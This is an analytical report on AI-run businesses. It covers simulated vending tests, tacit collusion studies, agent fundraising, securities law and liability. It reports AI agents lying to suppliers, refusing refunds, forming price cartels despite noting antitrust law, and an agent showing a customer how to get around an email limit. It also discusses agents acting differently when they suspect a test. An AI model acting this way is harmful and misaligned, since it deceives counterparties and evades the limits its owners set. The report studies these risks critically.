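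The older Opus 4.6 did similar things. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model told a supplier it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. In fact, it had also been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

OpenAI's models had a better record until September 2026, when GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy. The note may matter more than any single shipment, because an agent that relies on its notes will treat a past choice as a standing rule.

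Agents also avoided refunding customers. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, or six simulated years, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is close to paying nothing, though we can't calculate a refusal rate without knowing how much customers were owed. Opus 4.6 reviewed its own year and listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies, crediting it with saving hundreds of dollars. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds.

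### Cartels in the Arena

In one Arena game, Opus 4.6 wrote to a rival that it and another seller were "coordinating pricing to avoid a race to the bottom". It proposed charging $2.50 for soda, crisps and sweets and $3.00 for water, according to Inc., a business magazine. The price of water then rose to $3, and the agent congratulated itself. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

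Opus 5 went further. It proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, against two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, as TechRepublic reports. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it. It later proposed much the same thing anyway, in the form of minimum prices or a division of the products between sellers. (Who would answer for such an agreement in law is a matter for the section on liability.)

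Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* compares two other Claude models in a different set of business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also interacted far more with the other agents, so it had more chances to make a deal.

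There is no clear evidence that agents earned more by cheating their rivals. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* attributes Opus 5's record of $11,182 to lies and broken agreements, but that score comes from the single-player test, which has no rivals. In the Arena round of 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

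Honesty doesn't seem to rule out high earnings. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of all and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Opus 4.8 either, and that model earned much less than its predecessors. But it lost money partly because scam suppliers fooled it, which an agent can avoid without deceiving anyone.

Conduct can also change quickly from one model to the next. Opus 5 colluded in every game, but two months later Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and never did. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

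### Whether the agents knew it was a simulation

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score* claims that the models knew the business was simulated. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News that models now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation", but he was talking about models in general, not about a count of Vending-Bench runs. The instructions present the job as real and give San Francisco street addresses for the office and the vending machine.

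An agent that believed it was playing a game might treat a false quote like a bluff in poker. In its guidance to Claude, Anthropic generally accepts that the model may exploit mistakes in a training environment, which could encourage this. But Anthropic also warns that such environments can be hard to tell from real use. An agent that lies only when it thinks nobody real is listening will therefore lie to a real supplier if it mistakes a real business for a simulation. An agent that thinks its developer is testing its honesty may instead behave better than it would in a real shop, in which case the simulation would understate the problem.

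### High prices without an agreement

The Arena cartels left a trail of emails. Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging a word, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two vending machines sell 100 cans of soda a day between them, at any price up to $2.50, and each can costs its seller $1.00. If both charge $2.50, each sells 50 cans and makes $75 a day. If one drops to $2.40, it takes all the customers and makes $140 that day. But if its rival retaliates and both prices fall to $1.10, each makes only $5 a day. Undercutting therefore gains $65 once and loses $70 every day afterwards. A seller that remembers the last price war, or can foresee one, has a good reason to keep its price at $2.50, even if neither seller proposes an agreement.

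*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews experiments with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that have brought the highest rewards. Independent Q-learning programs can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating, but whether these prices last depends on the timing of price changes and what each program can observe.

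*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) brought language models into this research. Its agents set prices for competing products over many rounds and soon reached prices and profits above the competitive level, without being told to collude. The high prices appeared to result partly from the agents trying to avoid a price war. Changing seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions also had a large effect on prices. This is awkward for regulators, because an owner could unintentionally write an instruction that produces high prices, and someone reading it might see nothing wrong.

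Later work found other ways that agents avoid competition. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to sell, and the total determines the price. *Institutional AI* replicates a 2024 experiment in which agents with a lasting memory sold several products in such markets. The agents divided the products between them, again without direct communication. Each firm then faced less competition in its own speciality, and a regulator who looked only for matching prices could miss the arrangement. *Institutional AI* also describes 2026 work by Affonso, which found that online platforms and their sellers can separately learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents at the customers' expense.

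*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the sellers run on different language models. Real markets would probably be more like this, and a rule that worked on one developer's models might not work on another's.

### When no agent sees the whole wrong

A Vending-Bench agent does all the work of its business. When Opus 5.5 claimed that its supplier charged $1.00, it could see that the true price was $1.35, so Andon Labs could call the statement a lie. In a company that divides its work among sub-agents, one might make the same false claim in an email without any of them lying, because the sub-agent writing the email might not know the true price.

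Suppose a purchasing agent reports to the lead agent, "We pay $1.35 for soda and have asked for $1.00." The lead agent shortens this to "soda, $1.00" in its brief to a negotiating agent, which tells a new supplier that the company now pays $1.00. The supplier lowers its price because of this false statement. Yet none of the agents lied by Andon Labs' definition, because the purchasing agent's report was accurate, the lead agent wrote a careless summary, and the negotiating agent repeated what its brief told it.

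Rules can combine in the same way. A customer service agent may pay only the refunds that the finance agent approves. To prevent fraud, the finance agent approves only claims that include a photograph of the faulty item. But the web agent has built a complaint form that does not accept photographs, to keep the site fast. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they prevent every customer from getting a refund. An auditor who read only one agent's log would find nothing wrong, but could quickly spot the problem by comparing the number of refunds requested with the number paid.

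Dividing work among agents can also leave a sub-agent with no apparent reason to refuse. Opus 5.5 turned down collusion because it could see that the other agents were proposing it. If a lead agent had made the deal and then told a pricing sub-agent to charge $2.50 for soda, the sub-agent would have seen an ordinary price. A lead agent could therefore avoid its sub-agents' objections just by leaving out the reason for an instruction.

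More agents can also mean more chances for one of them to object, if at least one sees enough to know what is happening. But oversight by a second agent does not guarantee an objection. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive in Project Vend, saw most of what Claudius was doing and still approved most of its requests. Vending-Bench can't measure how often dividing work hides wrongdoing, because each business in it has only one agent.

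### From the simulation to a real market

There are good reasons not to read these results as a forecast. The suppliers are part of the simulation, and one of them cut its price on the strength of an unsupported claim. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice, or remember the lie next year. Andon Labs also designed some suppliers to cheat, which could make bluffing look like the normal way to do business. (Plenty of human buyers invent competing offers too.)

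The agents also face almost no consequences, and no court fines them for forming a simulated cartel. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and weekday among the influences on sales, but not how the agent treated its earlier customers, so refusing a refund doesn't reduce later sales. Unlike most real firms, the agent also knows in advance which day it will stop trading. In the soda example, an agent would gain by undercutting its rival on the last day because no price war could follow, and an agent that expects its rival to reason this way may break the truce earlier.

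The strongest evidence for caution about simulated results comes from Andon Market, Andon Labs' own shop. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 simulated runs, yet as Luna it excused an employee who opened the shop very late. Its behavior probably depends on its instructions, the people it deals with and what it can gain, so nobody can apply the simulated cartel rate to real companies.

Some of the simulations' artificial features resemble real conditions, however. An owner who writes instructions for an agent may well ask it to maximise profit and not mention honesty, because he takes honesty for granted. The threat of a court award is also a weak deterrent for a company that holds $500 and has a dozen sister companies. *Institutional AI* notes that automatic repricing is widespread on platforms such as Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there is already between programs.

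Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act is harder to dismiss. The agent had identified the legal problem, so better knowledge of the law would not have stopped it. A useful next experiment would keep the same machine and models but add fines, customers who remember past dealings, and an instruction to obey the law and tell the truth. Lies and cartels that persisted under those conditions would be a much more serious warning, while their disappearance would suggest that they came more from the test's instructions and incentives than from the models.

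For someone who deals with an AI-run company, the differences between models may matter more than any overall rate. By Andon Labs' figures, an owner who replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol would save about $700 a year on AI and keep 93% of the final balance. The company's suppliers would then be negotiating with an agent that lies to them, though its name, registration and bank account would stay the same.

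## Raising money from investors

An agent can now do most of the preparation for a funding round, from listing investors to answering their questions, but people still have to approve the sale of shares. An investor who believes an invented sales figure can lose their whole investment, whereas a supplier who believes an agent's invented quote loses a little on each can of soda. The investor has to find out which company or person is responsible for each promise and how much that promise is worth.

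### The steps of a funding round

Suppose the company that sells the receipts add-on is a Delaware corporation and wants to raise $500,000. Its agent starts by making a list of investors, which it can do without a person's help. It can search for funds that have backed similar products at a similar stage and drop any that already own part of a rival.

The agent can also write to each fund and keep track of the replies, but the owner should set a limit on its emails that the agent can't change. Ben Cera founded Polsia, a service whose agents build and run small businesses for its customers. He told Warner, in *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, that Polsia limited each business to two cold emails a day, but a customer asked an agent how to get around the limit. The agent added strangers to the list of known contacts, which had no limit, and saved the method where other customers' agents could reuse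 it.

The agent can prepare the slides, a forecast and a demonstration for the pitch. Investors in a young company usually also want to meet the founder, because the company has little history to judge.

Investors then ask questions and check the company, a process called due diligence. The agent can fill the data room, the set of documents shared with investors, and answer questions at any hour. The investor's lawyers check who owns the shares, what the company owes and whether it owns its product. Ownership of the product is harder to establish when an agent wrote the code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, so the company may not hold copyright in some of its code.

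The company and the investor record the main terms in a term sheet. Most of it is not binding, but it often includes a binding promise by the company not to talk to other investors for about a month. US law on electronic contracts allows software to commit the company that uses it, even if no human reviewed the terms. An agent that can send email without approval might therefore bind the company to such a promise. The owner can reduce this risk by telling investors in writing that only a named person may agree to terms.

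An agent needs people to approve and sign a sale of shares. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, and the board normally has to approve new shares. The agent can draft the resolution and the purchase agreement and send them out for electronic signature, but the directors vote and an officer signs for the company.

Finally, the investor wires the money. Fraudsters sometimes email false bank details just before a payment, so the investor should first confirm the account by phoning a person at the company on a number the investor already had. After the payment, the agent can update the share register and draft Form D, the notice of a private offering that companies generally file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days of the first sale.

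### What the investor buys

An investor who buys equity becomes a part-owner. The size of the stake depends on the pre-money valuation, which is the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives. If that is $4.5 million and the investor adds $500,000, the company is worth $5 million after the deal and the investor owns 10%. A company with 9,000,000 existing shares would issue 1,000,000 new ones at $0.50 each. If the $4.5 million already included the new money, the same $500,000 would buy 11.1%, so the contract should state whether the valuation includes it.

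The company promises to issue the investor's 10% of the shares and normally guarantees certain facts, such as the accuracy of its accounts. The founder often guarantees nothing personally, and nobody promises that the shares will keep their value. If the accounts turn out to be false, the investor's contract claim is against a company that may already have spent the $500,000.

Professional investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them get their money back before other shareholders receive anything when the company is sold. If the sale left $3 million after debts, a 10% stake bought for $500,000 would bring in $300,000 as ordinary shares, but preferred shares would typically return the full $500,000.

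Delaware's draft law raises the possibility of an operating company limited to one member. An outside investor would then have to take equity in the parent. The investor would own 10% of the parent, and the parent would make the promise. If the parent had no other assets, the stake would be worth something only after the operating company had paid its suppliers, customers and lenders. The investor would also want the parent to promise not to move the business, or the agent that runs it, to a company outside the group.

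Equity is only one of the things an investor might buy.

| Instrument | What the investor gets | Whose promise it is | If the business fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | A share of dividends and of any sale price | The company that issues the shares | Collects only after every creditor |
| Convertible note | A loan that normally turns into shares at the next funding round | The company that borrows | Ranks as a creditor, usually without security |
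| Loan | Repayment with interest on agreed dates | The borrower and any guarantor | Ranks as a creditor, and can claim from a guarantor |
| Token | Whatever its terms grant, which may be nothing | The issuer, if there is one | Often has no claim |

A convertible note lets the company and its investors put off agreeing on what the company is worth, which is useful when an agent has been in business for only a few weeks. Suppose the $500,000 note has a valuation cap of $4.5 million, and the next investors value the company at $9 million. Ignoring interest, the note converts at $0.50 a share, while the new investors pay about $1.00. If there is no next round, the company has to repay the money. A bank that makes such a company an ordinary loan will probably ask a human to guarantee it.

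An investor can also contribute computing instead of money. Cera told GTMnow, a business podcast, that he was considering giving promising customers computing credits in return for perhaps 10% or 20% of their businesses. If a customer agreed, the investor would also be its main supplier and would set the price of the credits it contributed.

### Polsia's round

Polsia announced on 22 May 2026 that it had raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million. That valuation includes the new money, according to Schneider (2026) in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, so the investors bought 12% of the company. The investors included Sound Ventures and True Ventures.

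Accounts differ on how much the AI did. Chowdhry, in *Polsia*, quotes Cera's LinkedIn announcement, which said the AI handled the data room, briefed investors and answered their diligence questions. Cera wrote, "I joined the final calls. That was the job." Noqta's *Polsia Raises $30M as Its AI Autonomously Runs 7,600 Businesses* (2026) claims that the AI also approached investors and negotiated terms, and that Cera "just showed up for signatures". But Noqta cites Digg, a site that collects links, as its source.

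Cera's fullest account, on GTMnow, suggests a smaller role for the agent. He connected it to his email address and told it to answer every message. He and the agent built a public dashboard that served as the data room. It showed live customer numbers and had a chat window for questions about the business. Cera then posted about the round on Twitter and emailed a few investors. As the posts spread, many more wrote to him. He met some of them in person, and the deal moved quickly after that. Most of the investors already knew his earlier backers, and they also checked his background.

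That account doesn't mention the AI negotiating terms. The podcast's introduction advertises "agent-led investor calls", but Cera describes only emails and a chat window. He calls the exercise a "stunt" to market the product. He still had the $1 million he raised in 2025 and didn't urgently need more, so he could risk it failing.

The investors have said little about what the AI did. According to the newsletter Savvy Monk, True Ventures posted that Cera had made the solo founder a reality, but this is praise for the founder. *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026) had already listed True Ventures as a Polsia investor in Fortune two months earlier, so the AI had not won over a stranger.

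Garfinkle also reported that the founder, whom he calls Ben Broca, relied on an outside law firm and an infrastructure company as part of a "virtual team". By May the founder was working with four startups whose engineers built parts of the system, so the "zero employees" figure leaves out people who worked on Polsia without being on its payroll.

The evidence suggests that the AI answered many investors' first questions and managed a crowded inbox, which would save a founder weeks of work. Cera still attracted most of the attention, chose whom to meet and closed the deal. As with Zeta Labs, the money went to the firm that sells the agents, not to the companies the agents run. Cera told Warner that about 10% of those companies had earned at least a dollar, and that the most he had seen one make was $3,000 or $4,000.

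### Feltsense's AI founders

Feltsense (2026), a San Francisco startup, wants AI agents to raise money for the companies they start. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $5.1 million, in a round led by Draper Associates, to build agents that think up products, make them and find customers. It plans to launch tens of thousands of these "agentic founders". Feltsense would keep ownership of the companies, though the agents could raise outside capital "by exchanging equity stakes".

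The agents would have no equity of their own to sell. Either the new company would issue shares and receive the money, or Feltsense would sell some of its shares in the company and receive the money itself. An investor who wants to fund the company's growth would do better to buy new shares.

"Retains ownership" could also mean a smaller share over time. If Feltsense began with 100% and the company sold 10% to new investors in each of three rounds, Feltsense would still hold 0.9³, or about 73%. It could dismiss the agent or close the company, but the outside investors could do neither unless a contract gave them the right. An agent negotiating with those investors would be acting for a company that Feltsense controlled, so the investors' interests could easily conflict with Feltsense's. The announcement describes plans rather than completed deals.

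### Truth Terminal and agent tokens

An agent can also receive money without having a company. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey, posted odd and often obscene jokes on Twitter in 2024 and asked for funds. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as an unconditional grant.

Andreessen got no share in future earnings and no right to repayment in return for the bitcoin, and there was no company in which he could have held shares. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the bitcoin probably belonged to him legally, whatever he and Andreessen intended.

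In October 2024 somebody else created a crypto token called GOAT, based on one of the bot's running jokes, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Within weeks the tokens in circulation were worth hundreds of millions of dollars at market prices. People also sent tokens to the bot's wallet, and its holdings came to be worth more than a million dollars on paper. Andreessen said he had nothing to do with GOAT. A buyer of GOAT owned no part of Truth Terminal and could profit only if somebody later paid more for the token.

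Platforms such as Virtuals Protocol let users create an agent and a linked token together. Some of these projects promised to spend part of an agent's revenue buying back its tokens, which could raise their price. Such a token still isn't a share in a company, because its holder usually can't vote, inspect the accounts or replace the people in charge.

Outsiders can attach a token to a company that doesn't want one. When Warner asked about a "Polsia coin", Cera said that he would never endorse any coin and that crypto promoters had pressed him to. He acknowledged that people could manipulate Polsia's Twitter agent, which had no rule against posting about coins. A post from a company's account therefore doesn't prove that the company issued a token or will honour it.

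### Who answers under securities law

US securities law covers shares and most convertible notes. It also usually covers a stake in an LLC whose investors leave the management to others, as outside investors in an AI-run LLC normally do. A company that sells any of these must register the offering with the SEC or qualify for an exemption.

The exemption a company chooses limits what its agent may say in public. Under the SEC's Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount but may not advertise the offering. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but every buyer must be an accredited investor, such as a person worth more than $1 million excluding their home, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. An agent that emails strangers or posts about the round could make 506(b) unavailable before a lawyer has seen the plan. A round as public as Polsia's would probably have to use 506(c).

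Securities law also requires an issuer, the legal person whose securities the investor buys. For shares, the issuer is the company that creates them. A human representative signs the company's Form D, which must also name its directors and executive officers. If no company issued a token, a regulator would look for the people who created, sold or promoted it.

Whether a token counts as a security often depends on the test in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), where the US Supreme Court asked whether people invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from the efforts of others. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that typical meme coins are not securities, because their buyers rely on speculation rather than on anyone's management. That reasoning might cover GOAT, but it fits less well when a promoter tells buyers that an agent will run a business and use the profits to support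 the token's price.

A promoter would probably struggle to argue that, because an agent isn't a person, its efforts are not the efforts of "others". People built the agent, pay for its computing and advertise its abilities, and courts applying the *Howey* test look at how a scheme works in practice.

False statements are the most likely source of legal trouble. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits material misstatements in connection with the sale of a security. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. When an agent emails investors on a company's behalf, the maker is most naturally the company, and perhaps also the founder who connected the agent to the inbox.

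A claimant must also show intent or, in most US courts, recklessness. A founder could say that they did not know what the agent had written, but this defence would be less convincing if the founder had told the agent to answer every investor and never checked its figures. An agent that invented a rival investor's offer, as Opus 5.5 invented a supplier's price in the vending simulation, would be making a false statement to sell a security.

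The GTMnow interview may contain a real example of a careless figure. According to its automatic transcript, Cera said Polsia's agent was telling investors it was raising money at a valuation of $2 billion, eight times the final one. The transcript garbles many words, so this number may be wrong. An asking price is also not a statement about the company's accounts, but the same agent was answering questions about how many customers stayed.

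Investors can protect themselves by putting every figure they rely on into the signed contract. A company that guarantees a revenue figure in the contract is normally liable if it is wrong, even if nobody meant to deceive. Many contracts exclude earlier emails and conversations, so a figure given only in a chat may give the investor no contractual claim.

The firm that supplies a fundraising agent may also have to register as a broker, because US law generally requires this of people in the business of arranging securities sales for others. A monthly software fee would cause little concern, but a fee of 5% of the money raised would look much more like a broker's commission.

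### Can an AI's pitch persuade investors?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In three of the four experiments, people discussed a British policy question by text and rated their agreement before and after. They were not told whether their partner was human.

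The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seemed to come from writing more, since it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

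A fourth experiment used real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group chatted about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

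The study didn't test investors. Unlike someone deciding what to do with £1, a fund manager can take weeks over a decision, demand bank records and meet the founder, as Polsia's investors did. The study's human persuaders also didn't include experienced salespeople or negotiators, so it can't show that an agent would raise more than a good founder.

One finding that seems relevant to due diligence is that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. An agent could answer two hundred questions overnight and make more claims than a small fund has time to check. The fund should ask the agent for the underlying documents and give no weight to answers it can't verify.

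The donation result applies more directly to people who buy small stakes or tokens after an online chat. They may pay within minutes, so it matters little to the seller that the effect fades. Some investors may also stop reading pitches themselves. GTMnow's host mentioned an investor at Flex Capital who expected first meetings to be between two agents by the end of 2026. Experiments on human readers can't show how such a meeting would go.

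### What an investor should check

**Control of accounts and keys.** The investor should get a list of every person and program that can move money or change passwords at the company's bank, payment processor, cloud provider, code store and domain registrar. Anyone who has seen a crypto wallet's secret key may have kept a copy, so after the deal closes, the company should move its tokens to a new wallet that requires approval from two people.

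Polsia's headline revenue of about $10 million was a run rate. Cera calculated it by multiplying the previous 30 days of revenue by twelve, and included one-off purchases and money that customers spent on advertising. In *Polsia raised $30M; source map*, an anonymous critic, not-chatgpt5, cited a figure of $9.70 million from Polsia's public data but found that subscriptions accounted for only $4.63 million of it. The $250 million valuation was therefore about 26 times the $9.70 million total and 54 times the subscription revenue.

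Cera told Warner that about half of Polsia's customers left in the first month and half of the rest in the second, which leaves about a quarter after two months. not-chatgpt5 calculated that 0.04% would remain after a year, assuming that 48% leave every month. That estimate is probably too low, because customers who stay past the first few months often leave at a slower rate. Polsia was too new for Cera to have the data to check this.

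Warner also asked Cera to show the company's Stripe account on screen. Cera declined and said he would do it on Twitter instead. He had no duty to show private accounts to an interviewer, but an investor should insist on read-only access to the payment processor and compare its records with bank statements. The investor should also choose some customers and phone them, because an owner with a dozen AI-run companies could have them buy from one another, and those payments would look genuine in Stripe.

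**Dependence on one model supplier.** Cera said Polsia's bill from Anthropic had reached $1.5 million in one month. A revenue run rate of $10 million is about $833,000 a month, so the bill would have been nearly twice the company's revenue. He was moving work to cheaper models on rented processors. An investor should see the invoices and watch the company do a week's normal work on a second model. The test should include the company's emails to customers and suppliers, since those written by a cheaper model may also be less honest.

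**Who can replace the agent.** Shareholders can normally vote out directors, but the agent isn't a director, and a 10% shareholder couldn't remove one alone. The investor therefore needs a contract that names a person who can switch the agent off and requires consent before anyone changes its model or main instructions. If the company runs on someone else's platform, the platform's operators may have final control over the agent. not-chatgpt5 claims that Polsia's code lets its operators impersonate, halt or delete any customer's company. Nobody has independently confirmed this, but an investor in a company that runs on such a platform should make sure the company keeps its own copies of its code and customer records. Before investing, the investor could ask the named person to switch the agent off for a day and handle the orders, payments and customer emails without it.

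## Who is liable when an AI-run company causes harm

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder gives the work to three AI agents instead of hiring staff. One copies market data from websites, another searches patent databases for prototype ideas, and the third prepares forecasts for investors. The founder gives the first instructions and then leaves the agents to work alone. Kolt asks whether the agents kept to the websites' terms, respected other inventors' rights and told investors the truth. If they didn't, the agents can't be held liable because they aren't legal persons, so a legal person has to answer for what they did.

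The injured party must prove different things for different claims. A US company that sells a patented invention without permission infringes the patent even if nobody at the company knew the patent existed. A company that breaks website terms it agreed to is in breach of contract, whatever it intended. Fraud, such as misleading investors, normally requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This makes fraud, the most serious of these accusations, the hardest to prove when software wrote the statement.

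Suppose the founder adds a lead agent with a sales sub-agent, and the sub-agent falsely tells a small accounting firm that an outside auditor has tested the product's security. The firm pays $12,000 for a year's use, the product leaks its clients' records, and the firm spends another $80,000 repairing the damage. The start-up has $5,000 in the bank. The accounting firm could try to recover its $92,000 from the start-up, its owner, the person who deployed the agents, or the developer of the AI model they run on.

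### The company

The start-up is the easiest defendant to reach because it is the party to the contract and is bound by promises made through its software. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, gives an example in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021). A colleague was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. Possibly no human knew the new figure, but it would still bind the employer.

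In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Lawyers wouldn't normally call the software the company's agent. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, and Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that both must be persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

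The label makes little difference in a contract claim. It matters more for fraud and negligence, because an employer is automatically liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, and a tool cannot commit a wrong. If the AI is treated as a tool, the accounting firm may have to show that the start-up itself was at fault.

To prove fraud, it would also have to show what the start-up knew, and courts usually decide what a company knew by looking at what its people knew. The founder knew that no audit had taken place but not that the sub-agent had claimed one. The sub-agent wrote the claim, but the law doesn't recognise software as having knowledge. A court could extend the usual rule and decide that a company knows whatever is in its own records. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that avoids the problem by using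 objective standards. Under such a standard, a court might ask whether a careful company would have let this statement reach a customer, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

The accounting firm can recover something without proving fraud. A customer who relied on an important false statement can often cancel the contract and get its money back, even if the statement was an honest mistake. Many state laws against deceptive selling don't require intent either, although some protect only consumers. If the firm did prove fraud, it could also win punitive damages and overcome a contract clause that capped the start-up's liability at, say, the $12,000 price. But a start-up with only $5,000 couldn't refund the full $12,000, let alone pay more.

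### The owner and the person who deployed the agents

Limited liability normally protects the founder's savings from the start-up's debts. Delaware's draft bill would give an AIC's member similar protection, though its extent is in dispute. A court can set limited liability aside, which is called piercing the corporate veil. It usually requires evidence that the owner treated the company as an extension of himself and that respecting the separation would produce fraud or injustice. Typical signs are that the owner paid household bills from the company's account, kept no proper records, or never gave the company enough money for its business. The company's inability to pay its debts is not enough by itself.

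AI agents may make these signs less useful. Careless owners often failed to keep separate accounts and minutes for a dozen companies because it took effort. An agent can keep them all in order with almost no effort, so a claimant has to rely mainly on how little capital each company had. Creditors can also often recover profits that the start-up paid to its founder when it was already unable to meet its debts.

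Limited liability doesn't protect people from the consequences of their own wrongs. Whoever deployed the agents, whether the founder or an employee, may be personally liable for deploying them carelessly, for example by letting a sales agent write to customers with no list of approved claims. A negligence claim doesn't require that this person knew the agent's statement was false. But courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, though they make exceptions for some false business information. There is also no settled standard of care for supervising a sales agent, and the founder will argue that nobody could have predicted the particular false claim the agent made up.

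That last argument is getting weaker. Andon Labs has published the names of models that lied to suppliers in its simulations, so an owner who picks one of them and tells it to maximise profit has had some warning. The owner's instructions could also be evidence. The developer who told Jace to find a client "by any means necessary" did no harm, but if a similar case involved fraud, the claimant's lawyer could cite that phrase from the log.

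Kolt mentions that it is difficult to hold a founder vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong without being at fault. This kind of liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and software is not a legal person. Legislators could make founders liable by statute, as some have done for the owners of dangerous dogs, which aren't legal persons either.

### The model's developer

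The developer is usually the only defendant with enough money to pay a large claim. The accounting firm has no contract with the developer, and the developer's terms with the start-up probably make the start-up responsible for how it uses the model. The firm's remaining option is product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even to people who didn't buy it.

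*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a Florida case in which a federal judge refused in 2025 to dismiss a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. The case also concerned a death, whereas the accounting firm has only lost money, and US product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, but only human beings can claim under it, and it doesn't cover a loss like the firm's.

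The firm would also have to prove a defect. The developer would reply that any general-purpose model will inevitably make some false statements, that the start-up wrote the instructions, and that a simple check would have caught the claim about the audit. The developer's case would be weaker if its own tests had shown the model inventing credentials and it had sold the model for sales work anyway.

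### A company with no members

The accounting firm could at least name the start-up's founder. Bayern has argued since 2014 that US law permits a company with no owner at all. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), he observed that Bitcoin lets software hold money without a bank, and proposed an LLC without members as its legal form. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the procedure in four steps:

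1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

An AI-run company would still have to obey the law, and people could sue it. The software running it needn't be very intelligent. It could broker cloud storage, for example, but it would need a lawyer on retainer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

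Nobody disputes the first step, though lawyers were once suspicious even of companies with a single owner. One possible objection to the second is that a promise to do whatever software decides is too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. The third step is simple if the founder owns the software, but harder for a company like Kolt's start-up, which would probably rent its AI model. Such a company would own its instructions and records, but the model's developer could still end its access to the model.

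Most of the argument concerns the fourth step. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that this is a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't say otherwise. The Act lists the rules on dissolution that an agreement can't change, such as a court's power to dissolve a company for illegal conduct, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list. Fagan reads the Act the same way in a long footnote, but in his main text he calls companies without human managers "likely prohibited" and their legality after 90 days uncertain.

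State laws differ on how long an LLC can go without members. Bayern and Fagan both note that New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the LLC's operating agreement sets. But the period is meant to let the last member's representative bring in a new member, so a court might not accept an agreement that set it at a thousand years. When Bayern wrote in 2019, Virginia let an LLC begin without members and set no default time limit for finding one.

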